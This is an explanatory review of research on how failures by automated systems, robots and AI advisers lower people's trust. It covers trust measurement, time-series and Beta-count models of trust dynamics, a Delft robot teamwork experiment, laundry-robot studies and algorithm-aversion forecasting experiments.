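# How failures by automated systems reduce people's trust in them, and what changes the size of the loss

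## What trust in an automated system is and how a failure changes it

Trust in automation is a person's willingness to depend on a machine for something that matters and could go wrong. Psychologists and engineers began to study it in earnest in the 1980s, asking why people hand a task to a machine, how closely they watch it afterwards, and what makes them take the task back. The same questions now arise with robots, driverless cars and AI models that give advice.

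An automation failure occurs when an automated or AI system, in its user's view, does its task wrongly or not at all. A failure usually reduces the user's trust in the system, but the size of the loss varies a great deal. How harmful the loss is also varies, since a user who trusted a bad system too much is better off trusting it less.

### Trust, reliance, trustworthiness and liking

When a driver uses a navigation app to get to work, her *trust* is her willingness to be vulnerable to what the app does, such as being late if the route is bad. Trust is an attitude, so other people can't observe it directly. *Reliance* is her behavior, which here means whether she takes the turn the app proposes or drives her usual way. *Trustworthiness* is a property of the app. It includes how good the routes are, whether the app's company picks them for her benefit, and whether the company keeps to rules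 she would accept. *Liking* is whether she finds the app pleasant to use, and it can differ from reliance. If she is lost, for example, she may follow the app's directions even though she dislikes its voice.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review on which much later work builds, describes trust as an attitude that comes from a person's beliefs about a machine, such as the belief that a navigation app's maps are up to date. This attitude leads to an intention to rely on the machine, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow, which they often don't. For example, a driver may trust the app but leave it off because she has no time to type in the address.

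Definitions differ over where in this chain trust sits. Lee and See define it as an attitude, roughly the expectation that the machine will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman had earlier, in 1995, defined trust inside organisations as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention. One later questionnaire combines the two. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an entry in an online catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, quotes its wording: "the attitude of a user to be willing to be vulnerable". This difference matters little in the experiments, but distinguishing trust, however defined, from behaviour matters a lot.

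Mayer and his co-authors also divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the person who trusts) and integrity. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (2023), which reports a Delft experiment, uses the same three parts and treats trustworthiness as an objective property and trust as a subjective attitude. For machines, Lee and See instead use performance (what the system does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why its designers built it).

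How much people like a system should be measured separately from how capable they think it is, because different things affect each. Cameron, de Saille and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust*, asked 326 people about a guide robot that had made an error. People liked the robot more if it simply apologised, and thought it more capable if it identified the mistake and said it would fix it.

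Some sociologists would object to the word "trust" here. In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) explain that trust between people requires that the other party could betray you, whereas a robot can only disappoint you. On that view, the driver merely relies on her app, as she relies on her brakes. Lee and See had recognized this problem and gave the partial answer that a machine has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. The dispute matters in practice because the most popular trust questionnaire includes betrayal.

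### How researchers measure trust

The questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 has twelve statements that people rate from 1 to 7. They include "The system is reliable" and "I can trust the system", but the list opens with "The system is deceptive" and "The system behaves in an underhanded manner", which a driver whose app has just sent her into a closed road may not know how to rate. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) includes an expert review that criticizes the original paper for not defining trust and not testing whether the scale gives consistent answers or measures what it should.

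Even so, the questionnaire is popular. Kohn and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found thirty kinds of trust measure in the literature, and this was the most common questionnaire with a cited source. Researchers more often wrote their own, typically a single question about how much the person trusts the system.

Researchers can also measure trust by counting how often people accept the system's advice, leave it in control when they could step in, or check its work. Response times are harder to interpret. Someone who accepts advice quickly probably trusts it, but someone who reacts slowly to an alarm may also trust the system, so much that she had stopped paying attention. A fast reaction can therefore indicate trust in one experiment and wariness in another, and Kohn and colleagues describe the evidence on response times as mixed.

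The level of trust people report can depend on how it is measured. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people worked with an image-recognition aid, rated their trust on a slider after every trial, and filled in two standard questionnaires at the end. Among those whose aid was right 80% of the time, the average slider rating after the last trial was 74 out of 100, compared with 54 on one questionnaire, the Jian scale, and 56 on the other.

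People's trust ratings can also differ from their behaviour because trust is only one influence on behaviour. A busy operator may leave the machine in charge because she has no attention to spare. When the stakes are high, people tend to do the job themselves. Self-confidence also matters, because people tend to hand over a task when they trust the machine more than themselves. Two drivers who trust a navigation app equally can therefore behave differently if only one of them knows the town.

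In *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000), people running a simulated plant could hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator, but was in fact the same controller. Trust predicted whether people handed over the pump in both cases, but less strongly when they believed their partner was human.

### High trust and accurate trust

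Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. For example, an app can be excellent on motorways and poor in a town full of roadworks, so a well-calibrated driver trusts it more on the motorway. Overtrust is trusting or relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. Lee and See call the opposite error distrust.

People can rely on an automated system too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

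Automation bias means following a system's output over other evidence, even when the output is wrong. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* follows earlier work in counting inappropriate reliance as a form of this bias. In algorithm aversion, by contrast, people choose a human over an algorithm that performs at least as well, especially after they have seen the algorithm err.

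A fall in a trust rating can make a person's trust more accurate or less accurate. Suppose a navigation app sends a driver to a closed road. If she had believed the app was never wrong, trusting it less brings her closer to the truth, but if her trust already roughly matched the app's reliability, she may now trust it too little. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs to know how reliable the system was as well as how the ratings changed.

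A moderator is a factor that makes the effect of a failure on trust larger or smaller. Lee and See report a study of a vehicle navigation aid in which errors reduced trust more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Familiarity with the city was the moderator, probably because people who know the streets are more confident in their own judgement.

A mediator is a factor through which one thing affects another. The closed road lowers the driver's trust, and her lower trust leads her to take her own route tomorrow, so trust mediates the effect of the failure on her reliance. Trust would not be a mediator if she changed her route only because the road was still closed.

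### Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant

Many experiments measure trust only once, at the end. Lee and Moray (1992) measured it after every trial, so they could follow a loss of trust as it happened. According to Yang and colleagues, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave to an automatic controller. There were 60 trials over three days, and a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust, measured on a ten-point scale, rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply at both faults.

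Lee and Moray then fitted a time-series model, an equation in which trust on each trial depends on trust one trial earlier, on how much the plant produced, and on whether a fault occurred. In simplified form:

$$T_t = k\,T_{t-1} + p\,(\text{output}_t) - q\,(\text{fault}_t)$$

The number $k$, between 0 and 1, is the share of a loss in trust that carries over from one trial to the next. For illustration, suppose $k$ is 0.8 and a fault lowers trust by 3 points. Trust is still down 2.4 points one trial later, 1.9 after two trials, and about 0.3 after ten. Trust therefore has a kind of inertia, in that a fault has its largest effect at once and the effect fades over the trials that follow.

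Trust in the plant did not always fully recover, even when reliability improved. Lee and See suggest this can happen because an operator who has switched a pump to manual no longer sees how the automatic controller would have performed, so she gets no evidence that could change her mind.

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), the doctoral thesis that came out of this work, reports that trust, self-confidence and individual biases together explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how operators used the automatic controllers. That is a close fit for a psychological model, though part of it comes from the individual biases, which represent each person's standing preference. The thesis also reports that operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it.

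Much of this early research used simulated pasteurisers. FORRT's online atlas of replication studies records a failed 2021 attempt to repeat one of the main experiments, reported in Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). Lee and Moray's result comes from a related but separate experiment, and later experiments with quite different tasks have found the same sharp drops in trust.

### Trust as a running count

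The later model is simpler to state. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a running count of successes and failures. The person carries two numbers, $a$ for the good experiences and $b$ for the bad ones, and the model predicts that

$$\text{trust} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Each success adds a fixed amount to $a$, and each failure adds a fixed amount to $b$. These amounts can differ from each other and vary from person to person. The starting values of $a$ and $b$ represent the person's attitude before the first trial. The model is called the Beta model because it calculates trust as the average of a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1.

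Suppose the driver has reached $a=9$ and $b=1$, so her trust is 9/10, or 0.90. Each success adds 1 to $a$, but for her a failure counts three times as much, so it adds 3 to $b$. When the app sends her into the closed road, $b$ goes from 1 to 4 and her trust falls to 9/13, or 0.69. To get back to 0.90 with $b=4$, she needs $a=36$, which takes 27 straight successes. If the failure had added only 1 to $b$, her trust would have fallen only to 9/11, or 0.82, and 9 straight successes would have restored it.

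Suppose also that the app is right 90% of the time. The chance of 27 good routes in a row is then about 6%, so she will probably meet another failure before her trust has recovered from this one. Guo and Yang show that, in their model, trust settles after many trials at a level that depends only on the system's reliability and the two weights. If the weights are equal, that level is 0.90, and the driver's trust matches the app's reliability. If failures weigh three times as much as successes, the level is 0.75, and she still underrates the app after long experience with it.

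If a wrong route harms the user more than a good one helps her, she has reason to rely on the app less when much is at stake. But the greater harm is a poor reason to misjudge how often the app is right.

In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by an average of between 3.7 and 5.0 points, and a correct one raised it by between 1.2 and 1.9. This difference doesn't by itself prove that people give failures extra weight, because a user who weighs both equally can show it too. In the running count, a failure moves trust more than a success whenever trust is above one half, even with equal weights, since someone who already thinks well of a system learns little from one more success. At $a=9$, $b=1$, for example, a success adds less than 0.01 and a failure that counts once takes off 0.08.

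Fitting separate weights for successes and failures gives better evidence. Guo and Yang did this with data from 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials, and the weight on failures was larger for most of them. The final slider ratings in the study by Yang and colleagues also suggest that failures weigh more. With aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, trust ended at 57, 74 and 82, each below the aid's reliability. If failures counted three times as much as successes, trust would eventually fall to 44, 57 and 75, so a weight between one and a half and two fits these people better. This estimate treats a slider position as a probability, which it may not be, and forty trials may be too few for trust to settle. One proposed reason for the extra weight is the perfect automation schema, the expectation that machines work almost perfectly.

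The imbalance also varies with the situation. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge across 50 trials whether an AI's answer was right, based only on the confidence it displayed. They estimated separate learning rates for trials on which the AI was right and trials on which it was wrong. Whether right or wrong answers changed people's baseline trust more depended on whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, so people seem to learn most from whatever is most informative. However, this AI was wrong half the time and the task was to predict its errors, so the participants were in a different position from a driver who depends on her app.

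The Beta model forecasts trust well. Guo and Yang report a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's time-series model. They had limited the older model to the drones' record of successes and failures so that both models used the same information, which may have made the older one less accurate. Some people fitted neither model. Guo and Yang sorted the 39 participants into three types: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the count of successes and failures; "oscillators", whose ratings swung up and down; and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did.

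The two models also differ in how past experience changes the effect of a failure. In the time-series equation, the hundredth fault lowers trust as much as the first, and its effect then fades. In the running count, a failure lowers trust less after a long record. At $a=90$ and $b=10$, the triple-weight failure lowers trust only from 0.90 to 0.87. But the failure stays in the count permanently, and later successes can only reduce its share. This suits a system whose reliability never changes, which Guo and Yang assume, but is much less suitable for an app with a new version every month.

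### What the running count leaves out

People's trust depends on the order in which a system's successes and failures come, which a plain count leaves out. Lee and See cite evidence that people continue to trust and use a system less if it starts out unreliable and then improves, while trust holds up better when a good system gets worse. A count also leaves out the consequences of a failure. In a study by Yang and colleagues, participants who had the right answer at first and then received a wrong one from the aid lowered their trust rating by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong and 3.7 if it was right, although the aid's mistake was the same.

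The kind of error is also missing, since every failure adds the same amount. If an app always underestimates the journey by five minutes, the driver can add the five minutes herself, but she can't correct for an app that is occasionally and unpredictably wrong. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large constant one, although part of their evidence is the Muir and Moray experiment that failed to replicate.

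The formula also cannot represent who made the mistake, because it keeps one count for one machine. Many systems now work alongside a person, so an observer has to decide which of them to blame. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants judged human experts who had AI support. When the expert failed, trust in the expert fell, while trust in the AI did not detectably change. The analysis did not include a test of whether the two changes differed from each other, so it does not show how unevenly participants assigned blame.

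Finally, the formula leaves out anything said after a failure. An apology is neither a success nor a failure, so it doesn't change the running count. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites work by Han and Ko (2025) in which conspicuous errors sharply reduced trust and later corrections could restore part of it.

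## A robot teammate that starts breaking boxes

The running count describes what a user thinks of a machine. When the two work as a team, the machine also depends on the user, and a user who stops trusting it may stop helping it. Theories of trust between people predict that this will happen, but Salem and colleagues found in 2015 that people helped a faulty home robot about as readily as a working one. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human’s trustworthiness*, researchers at Delft University of Technology tested the prediction with a game in which a robot needs its partner's help and then begins to fail.

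### The game

Each of 54 participants worked with a virtual robot to move boxes out of a house, steering a figure around a flat map on a computer screen. Each team had 25 boxes to deliver to marked places before time ran out. A delivery earned the team ten points, plus five if the boxes arrived in the order shown. A box put down in the wrong part of the map broke.

The boxes came in three weights, which let the researchers see which participants were still cooperating with the robot. One partner could carry any of the twelve light boxes alone, while the five heavy ones needed both. A participant could carry each of the eight medium boxes with the robot, or carry it alone and walk thirty times more slowly. If every box had been heavy, a participant who had lost faith in the robot would have had to keep working with it or give up points, and nobody would have needed a partner if every box had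 been light. Every box earned the same ten points, so avoiding the robot was easy, but the bonus for the right order encouraged people to take each box as it came.

The robot also asked for help. When it reached a box that needed two carriers, a red exclamation mark appeared beside its head. It waited about ten seconds for the participant and then went to look for another box.

In the first game, the robot worked properly for everyone. In the second, it kept working properly for the 27 people in the control group. For the other 27, it was scripted to break eight boxes (two light, four medium and two heavy), put four light boxes in the wrong place and go to three boxes out of order. The consent form did not mention failures, because earlier work by Lewandowsky and colleagues suggested that faults people know about in advance may not reduce trust.

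After each game, participants rated their trust in the robot and how much they liked it. They also rated themselves as partners by moving a slider to show how much they agreed with statements such as "The robot was able to have complete confidence in my actions". The wording was extreme because people in a pilot study had agreed almost fully with milder versions.

### How far trust and liking fell

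| Average per person | Failure group, game 1 → 2 | Control group, game 1 → 2 | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot (1 to 5) | 4.15 → 1.44 | 4.15 → 4.02 | −2.57 |
| Liking of the robot (1 to 5) | 4.42 → 2.27 | 4.10 → 4.27 | −2.33 |
| Own trustworthiness (−100 to 100) | 45.7 → 30.6 | 48.0 → 59.3 | −26.5 |
| Seconds to answer the robot's call | 15.0 → 30.4 | 12.1 → 7.5 | +20.0 |
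| Calls for the robot's help | 7.0 → 4.9 | 6.2 → 6.5 | −2.3 |
| Boxes carried together per box carried alone | 1.18 → 0.83 | 1.11 → 1.02 | −0.26 |
| Boxes the participant broke | 0.11 → 0.22 | 0.37 → 0.15 | +0.33 |

The last column subtracts the control group's change from the failure group's to remove the effects of simply playing a second game, such as practice. For trust, the difference is 2.57 points on a scale that spans only four points, and the failure group's final average of 1.44 is close to the lowest possible score. Liking fell nearly as far. According to Nikki Bouman's master's thesis on the same experiment, also called *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (2022), all 27 people in the failure group ended up trusting and liking the robot less.

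The published paper also gives effect sizes, using a version of Cohen's *d*, which measures the gap between two groups relative to the spread among individuals. It reports 0.91 for trust (a large effect), 0.60 for liking (medium), and about 0.45 for both the self-ratings and the response time (small). These look too low. After the second game, the two groups' trust scores were 2.6 points apart with a typical spread of 0.6, which makes *d* more than 4. The published figures probably compare the groups over both games, including the first, when the robot worked for everyone. The table of tests also seems to swap the F values and the degrees of freedom, so the averages are safer to rely on.

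Much of this loss was justified, because a robot scripted to break or misplace twelve of 25 boxes is a worse partner than one that delivers them all. It is harder to tell whether trust fell too far, since no particular score on a five-point scale is the right one for such a robot. Unlike Lee and Moray's plant operators, the participants rated their trust only once per game, so the ratings do not show how much of the loss came from the first broken box. There was also no third game with a repaired robot to show how much trust would have returned.

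### The participants became less dependable

More unusually, participants' ratings of their own trustworthiness as partners fell by 15 points in the failure group and rose by 11 in the control group. Bouman's thesis breaks the rating down into its six questions. In the failure group, scores fell significantly on only one, which asked whether the robot could depend on the participant entirely to help when it asked. That score dropped from 55.8 to 4.7, which accounts for more than half of the total fall. So participants were mostly admitting that they had stopped coming to help when the robot asked, rather than rating themselves as less competent.

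The game's log supports them. The failure group took twice as long to answer the robot's calls in the second game, 30 seconds instead of 15, while the control group got faster. The calculation included a thirty-second penalty for each ignored call, so the 30-second average mixes slow help with no help. A few extreme cases also pulled the average up, so it doesn't show how long a typical person took to walk over. The failure group's median still rose sharply, from 5.8 to 16.0 seconds.

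The published analysis found no significant effect on the other three behavioural measures: how often participants called the robot for help, how many boxes they carried with it rather than alone, and how many boxes they broke. The first two did move in the expected direction, and when Bouman compared how much each person had changed between the games, the groups differed significantly on both (p = .014 and .026). The analyses may disagree partly because the published test is less sensitive to extreme scores. If that test also pooled the two games, as the effect sizes suggest, it would tend to miss a change that appears only in the second. The evidence that people called on the robot less and carried less with it is therefore stronger than the published analysis indicates, but weaker than the evidence on response times, which holds up under both analyses.

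Breaking boxes was a poor measure. The researchers had expected disillusioned participants to smash the heavy boxes, because they could skip a broken box and still get the bonus for the right order. But people disliked breaking things even in the tutorial, and the few who broke boxes had usually forgotten the rules.

A failing robot may get less help from its partner as well as doing less work itself. The Delft researchers suggest that a robot able to detect its own failure could apologise, explain, or plan for less help.

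### Whether lost trust caused the lost help

The faults may have made people less helpful by lowering their trust, which would make trust a mediator. The main evidence for this is a correlation of .49 between the change in a person's trust and the change in their rating of their own trustworthiness.

That correlation is inflated because it pools both groups. The faults lowered both ratings in one group and not in the other, so the two would correlate across the whole sample even if, within each group, the people who lost the most trust were no less helpful than the rest. A rough calculation from the averages and spreads in the thesis shows that the difference between the groups would by itself produce a correlation of about .38, so only a modest part of the .49 can come from differences between individuals. Liking could just as plausibly be the cause, since changes in liking and in trust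 correlated at .88, which makes their effects very hard to separate. The researchers leave the direction of cause open.

Another explanation, which involves neither trust nor liking, is that helping the robot had become a bad use of time. A box carried with the robot might break, whereas a light box earned the same ten points and needed no partner. After the second game, five times as many people in the failure group as before said they went first for boxes they could carry alone, while the number in the control group doubled. Someone who ignores the robot to raise the team's score is still serving the team, so it seems wrong to call her a less trustworthy member of it.

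But efficiency probably doesn't fully explain why people changed strategy. Twenty-two of the 27 people in the failure group attributed their change to the robot's performance or their trust in it. Carrying medium boxes alone also became much more common in that group. This is hard to justify as a way to save time, because it meant walking thirty times more slowly, and the robot was scripted to break only half of the medium boxes.

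Other features of the experiment limit how widely the result applies. The script included fifteen faults of three kinds in one game, so the experiment can't show which kind affected trust or how many faults it takes. The number of faults also depended on the participant, because the robot could not break a medium box that the participant insisted on carrying. Of the 54 participants, 44 were under 30, and all of them were playing only for points.

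The robot also appeared only on a screen. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, pooled 34 studies that compared robots in the room with robots on screens or in virtual reality. They found no significant difference in how human-like the robots seemed, how strongly people felt they were with a social being, or how engaged people were. This is mildly reassuring, but the results varied considerably between studies, and the analysis did not cover trust or willingness to help.

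### Robots that people keep helping

People sometimes keep helping a robot that fails repeatedly. Bajones, Weiss and Vincze (2016), in *Help, Anyone?*, had 38 people build Lego models in pairs while a robot 140 cm tall carried bricks and instructions between them. A hidden experimenter steered it. In the second of three rounds, every other movement went wrong, and the robot announced the problem and asked for a specific remedy, for example "I'm stuck. Please push me away from the obstacle." The participants kept helping, and malfunctions they could fix themselves did not seem to make them like the robot less or think it less intelligent.

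The results probably differ from Delft's partly because helping had different effects. A push put the Lego robot back to work, whereas a participant who answered the Delft robot's call risked seeing it break another box. No experiment has tested that explanation directly, and the studies differ in other ways. The Lego robot was in the room and explained what was wrong, and a second person nearby could see whether anyone helped.

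People have responded to unscripted robot errors both by helping and by disengaging. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) examined how people responded to real robot errors outside the laboratory. In the thirteen interactions with more than one error, people physically stepped in to help in nine and disengaged in six, for instance by looking at their phones or walking away, so at least two interactions included both responses. The sample is small, but it suggests that helping a robot and giving up on it can be stages of one encounter.

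### When errors make a robot more likeable

Liking for the robot fell steeply at Delft, but in several earlier experiments people preferred a robot that made mistakes. In *To err is robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) had a small humanoid robot called NAO interview people and then give them Lego tasks. With some participants it made eight errors, four of them technical failures and four breaches of social convention. These participants liked the robot significantly better than those who met a flawless one did, and did not rate it as significantly less intelligent.

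The usual explanation is the Pratfall Effect, the finding from the 1960s that people find a highly competent person more attractive after a blunder, perhaps because it makes the person seem more human. If that were the mechanism here, participants should also have rated the faulty robot as more human-like, but Mirnig and her co-authors found no significant difference in that rating.

A simpler possibility is that people find a robot's clumsiness charming only when it has no serious consequences for them. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2018 review by Shanee Honig and Tal Oron-Gilad, notes that the failures in these studies were not critical and had little personal relevance for the people who saw them. The Delft robot, by contrast, destroyed boxes that its partner was trying to deliver.

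### Failures that cost the user something

Honig and Oron-Gilad later tested the idea with Gideoni in *Is it personal?* (Gideoni, Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2022), which reports three experiments in which a total of 132 people sorted laundry with Sawyer, a real one-armed robot. To make the scene convincing, they projected a washing machine onto the wall and scented the room with fabric softener. Participants first did the job without planned failures and then did it again, in most cases with a robot that failed. The trust score was the sum of the answers to five questions and ranged from 5 to 25. A second score, from 1 to 5, combined how much people liked the robot with whether they would use it again.

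In the first experiment, 39 people brought clothes from home. The robot then dropped a garment belonging to either the participant or the laboratory on the floor or into a rubbish bin. Trust fell by 4.75 points when the garment was the participant's own and by 3.6 when it was the laboratory's, while it rose slightly among people who saw no failure. Both falls differed significantly from the change in the no-failure group, but not from each other. Each condition had only seven or eight people, too few to detect a small difference. Whether participants saw their own clothes dropped depended on whether they had put one of their own garments among the first five items, not on random assignment.

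The second experiment isolates the effect of cost better. Forty people each received 140 shekels (about $43) to pay for the robot's time and could keep whatever was left. They all saw the same five faults, which included the robot getting stuck and taking a needlessly long route, but they were charged different amounts. Trust fell by 0.4 points among people who paid nothing, 2.7 among those who paid 50 shekels, 4.9 at 70 shekels and 2.6 at 90. Only the 70-shekel group differed significantly from the group that paid nothing. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that the highest price seemed unrealistic, but with ten people per group, the smaller drop at 90 shekels could also be due to chance.

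Liking followed personal loss less closely. In the first experiment, the combined score was lowest (3.45) among people who saw their own clothes fall, but slightly higher when the robot dropped the laboratory's clothes (3.86) than when it dropped nothing (3.79). Direct comparisons between the groups showed no significant difference. In the second experiment, the score fell from 4.1 to 3.7 overall, with no significant difference between people who paid and those who didn't. These results fit the idea that a mistake makes a robot more likeable unless the person loses something because of it, but they don't establish it.

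In the third experiment, the robot spoke Hebrew, which has masculine and feminine words for "you", and it used the wrong one for either the participant or an experimenter. The 53 participants' trust in the robot and liking for it did not change. Most said afterwards that they had not noticed the error, so the experiment could not show whether a personal slight reduces trust more than a slight to someone else.

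Even the largest losses of trust in the laundry study were much smaller than the one at Delft. A fall of 4.9 across the five questions is about one point per question, compared with 2.7 points for the box-moving robot on a similar five-point scale. The Delft robot was scripted to make far more errors, which may be enough to explain the difference. But the participants also started with different expectations. Gideoni and her co-authors told everyone beforehand that the robot might make mistakes, whereas the people at Delft had just watched their robot play a whole game without any.

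## Forecasts by models and by people, and whose mistakes cost more trust

The Delft and laundry experiments compared a failing robot with a working one, so they can't show whether people lost trust because the partner that failed was a machine or would have lost it in any partner that failed. Testing this requires comparing a machine's mistakes with a person's. Forecasting suits this comparison well because a statistical model and a person can forecast the same outcome, and both are often wrong.

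### Betting on a model or on oneself

The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments in which people bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In Study 1, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They read details of real past applicants, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted each one's percentile rank among classmates. The ranking combined grades, classmates' respect and later success at work. The researchers also told participants about a model, built from the records of hundreds of earlier students, that made the same prediction from the same information.

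Participants were randomly divided into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the applicant's true percentile after each. Another made no forecasts but saw the model's, along with the true percentiles. A third made its own forecasts and also saw the model's. The control group had no practice round.

Everyone then had ten more applicants to forecast and earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for all ten.

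The model was the better choice, though far from perfect. In the paid round, its forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants' own. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 using the model's forecasts and $1.38 using their own.

People who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, were much less likely to bet on it. The paper's test statistics imply a gap of about 40 percentage points between people who had watched both forecasters and people who had never seen the model forecast. Of the 90 people who watched both, 61 saw the model outperform them, and even they were roughly 30 points less likely to choose it.

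| Average answer in Study 1 | Saw neither | Saw own forecasts | Saw model's forecasts | Saw both | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the model (1 to 5) | 3.04 | 3.17 | 2.49 | 2.63 | – |
| Confidence in oneself (1 to 5) | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.60 | 2.66 | – |
| Guess: model's forecasts within 5 percentiles | 47% | 48% | 28% | 37% | 18% |
| Guess: own forecasts within 5 percentiles | 37% | 27% | 33% | 32% | 14% |

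Watching the model forecast lowered people's confidence in it by about half a point. Their confidence in themselves fell by less after they saw their own errors, which were larger than the model's, and that drop was not statistically significant.

In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both forecasters, and their reluctance to use the model persisted under three different payment rules. Studies 3a and 3b, with 410 and 1,036 people online, used a different task, which was to rank American states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model's error on this task was about half that of the participants. People who had watched both forecasters were again less likely to choose the model than people who hadn't seen it, but the gap was only about 13 points in one study and 15 in the other. In Study 3a, the gap was no longer significant among people who had seen the model do better. A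 large enough advantage may therefore limit the loss of trust in a model, although these studies also differed from Study 1 in their participants and in having only one paid forecast.

In the four earlier studies, the human forecaster was the participant, so a preference for the human could simply have been a preference for one's own forecasts. In Study 4, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in Study 1. The gap was still about 24 points, but confidence in the two forecasters fell more evenly than before. Among people who watched only one forecaster, confidence was lower than in the control group by 0.44 points for the model and 0.32 for the stranger. Among people who watched both, it was lower by 0.43 points for the model and 0.14 for the stranger. The evidence that people forgive a human more easily is therefore weaker when the human is somebody else.

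### A preference that people lose

These experiments did not find that people dislike algorithms from the start, although the phrase "algorithm aversion" suggests it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that more people in the control groups chose the model than the human. They also complain that later papers often cite the experiments as evidence of a general dislike.

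Some experiments have found that people rely more on advice when they think it comes from an algorithm than when they think it comes from other people. In one, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. People moved 45% of the way towards it when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. They didn't learn how good the advice was, so the experiment measures how people treat an algorithm's advice before they have seen it fail.

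A 2025 meta-analysis by Jackson Lu and colleagues found that people tend to favour AI when they think it is more capable than a person and don't think the decision needs to be tailored to an individual. Otherwise, they tend to favour a human. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied the information they had about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. The study found no systematic preference for the human answers.

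The puzzle is why people who start out favouring a model abandon it after seeing its forecasts. In Study 1, seeing the model perform made people's beliefs about it more accurate. The control group thought its forecasts would be within five percentiles of the actual result 47% of the time, when the true figure was 18%. People who had seen it perform guessed 28% or 37%, still too high but closer.

People who had seen only the model's errors mistakenly judged it worse than themselves. They lowered their estimate of its success rate to 28% but still expected to succeed 33% of the time themselves, when they could have concluded that a student's success is hard for anyone to forecast. People who had watched both forecasters still rated the model slightly above themselves on average (37% against 32%), yet were among the least likely to choose it.

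Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. It seems people bet on the model only when it was clearly better. Part of the reason may be that people want some control over the outcome, since they use an imperfect model more readily when they can adjust its forecasts.

### Why a machine's mistake might count for more

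The most common explanation is the perfect automation schema, the expectation that machines will be right. People expect other people to make mistakes, so a machine's mistake surprises them more than a person's does and changes their opinion more. *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) summarises this argument and traces it to Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007).

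The forecasting data support a mild version of this idea. In Study 3b, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17 right. The true figures were 6 and 2, so people expected far too much of the model, though not perfection, and too much of themselves as well. After watching the model, people lowered their estimate for it to 15, and after watching themselves, they lowered their own to 8. Both estimates fell by about half, but the estimate for the model fell by more states because it had started higher.

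A different explanation is that people think machines can't learn from their mistakes, so they expect a machine to repeat an error that a person might make only once. Reich and colleagues argue for this explanation and found that people became more willing to use an algorithm when they learned that it could improve. Dietvorst and colleagues had already found signs of the same belief. On a scale where 3 meant the model and the human were equally good at learning from mistakes and 5 meant the human was much better, average answers ranged from 3.7 to 3.9.

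People may also judge an unfamiliar method more harshly than the customary one, whether or not it is a machine. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) tested this with 1,199 people in two studies, in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*. In one scenario, an admissions officer or an algorithm had to pick out 30 weak applicants from 100 in a college's test, and missed 16. In the other, a person or an algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers. The researchers told some participants that people usually did the job and others that algorithms did. Participants then recommended either humans or algorithms for the future.

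| Share still recommending the kind of decision-maker that had erred | Humans usually do the job | Algorithms usually do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions: human erred | 55% | 18% |
| Admissions: algorithm erred | 11% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers: human erred | 48% | 7% |
| Loudspeakers: algorithm erred | 6% | 31% |

When humans were the usual choice, a failed test hurt the algorithm far more than the human. When algorithms were the usual choice, the difference vanished in the admissions scenario and reversed in the other. But custom does not explain everything, because participants rated the algorithm's mistakes as more serious and worrying in all four comparisons, though by a smaller margin when algorithms were the norm.

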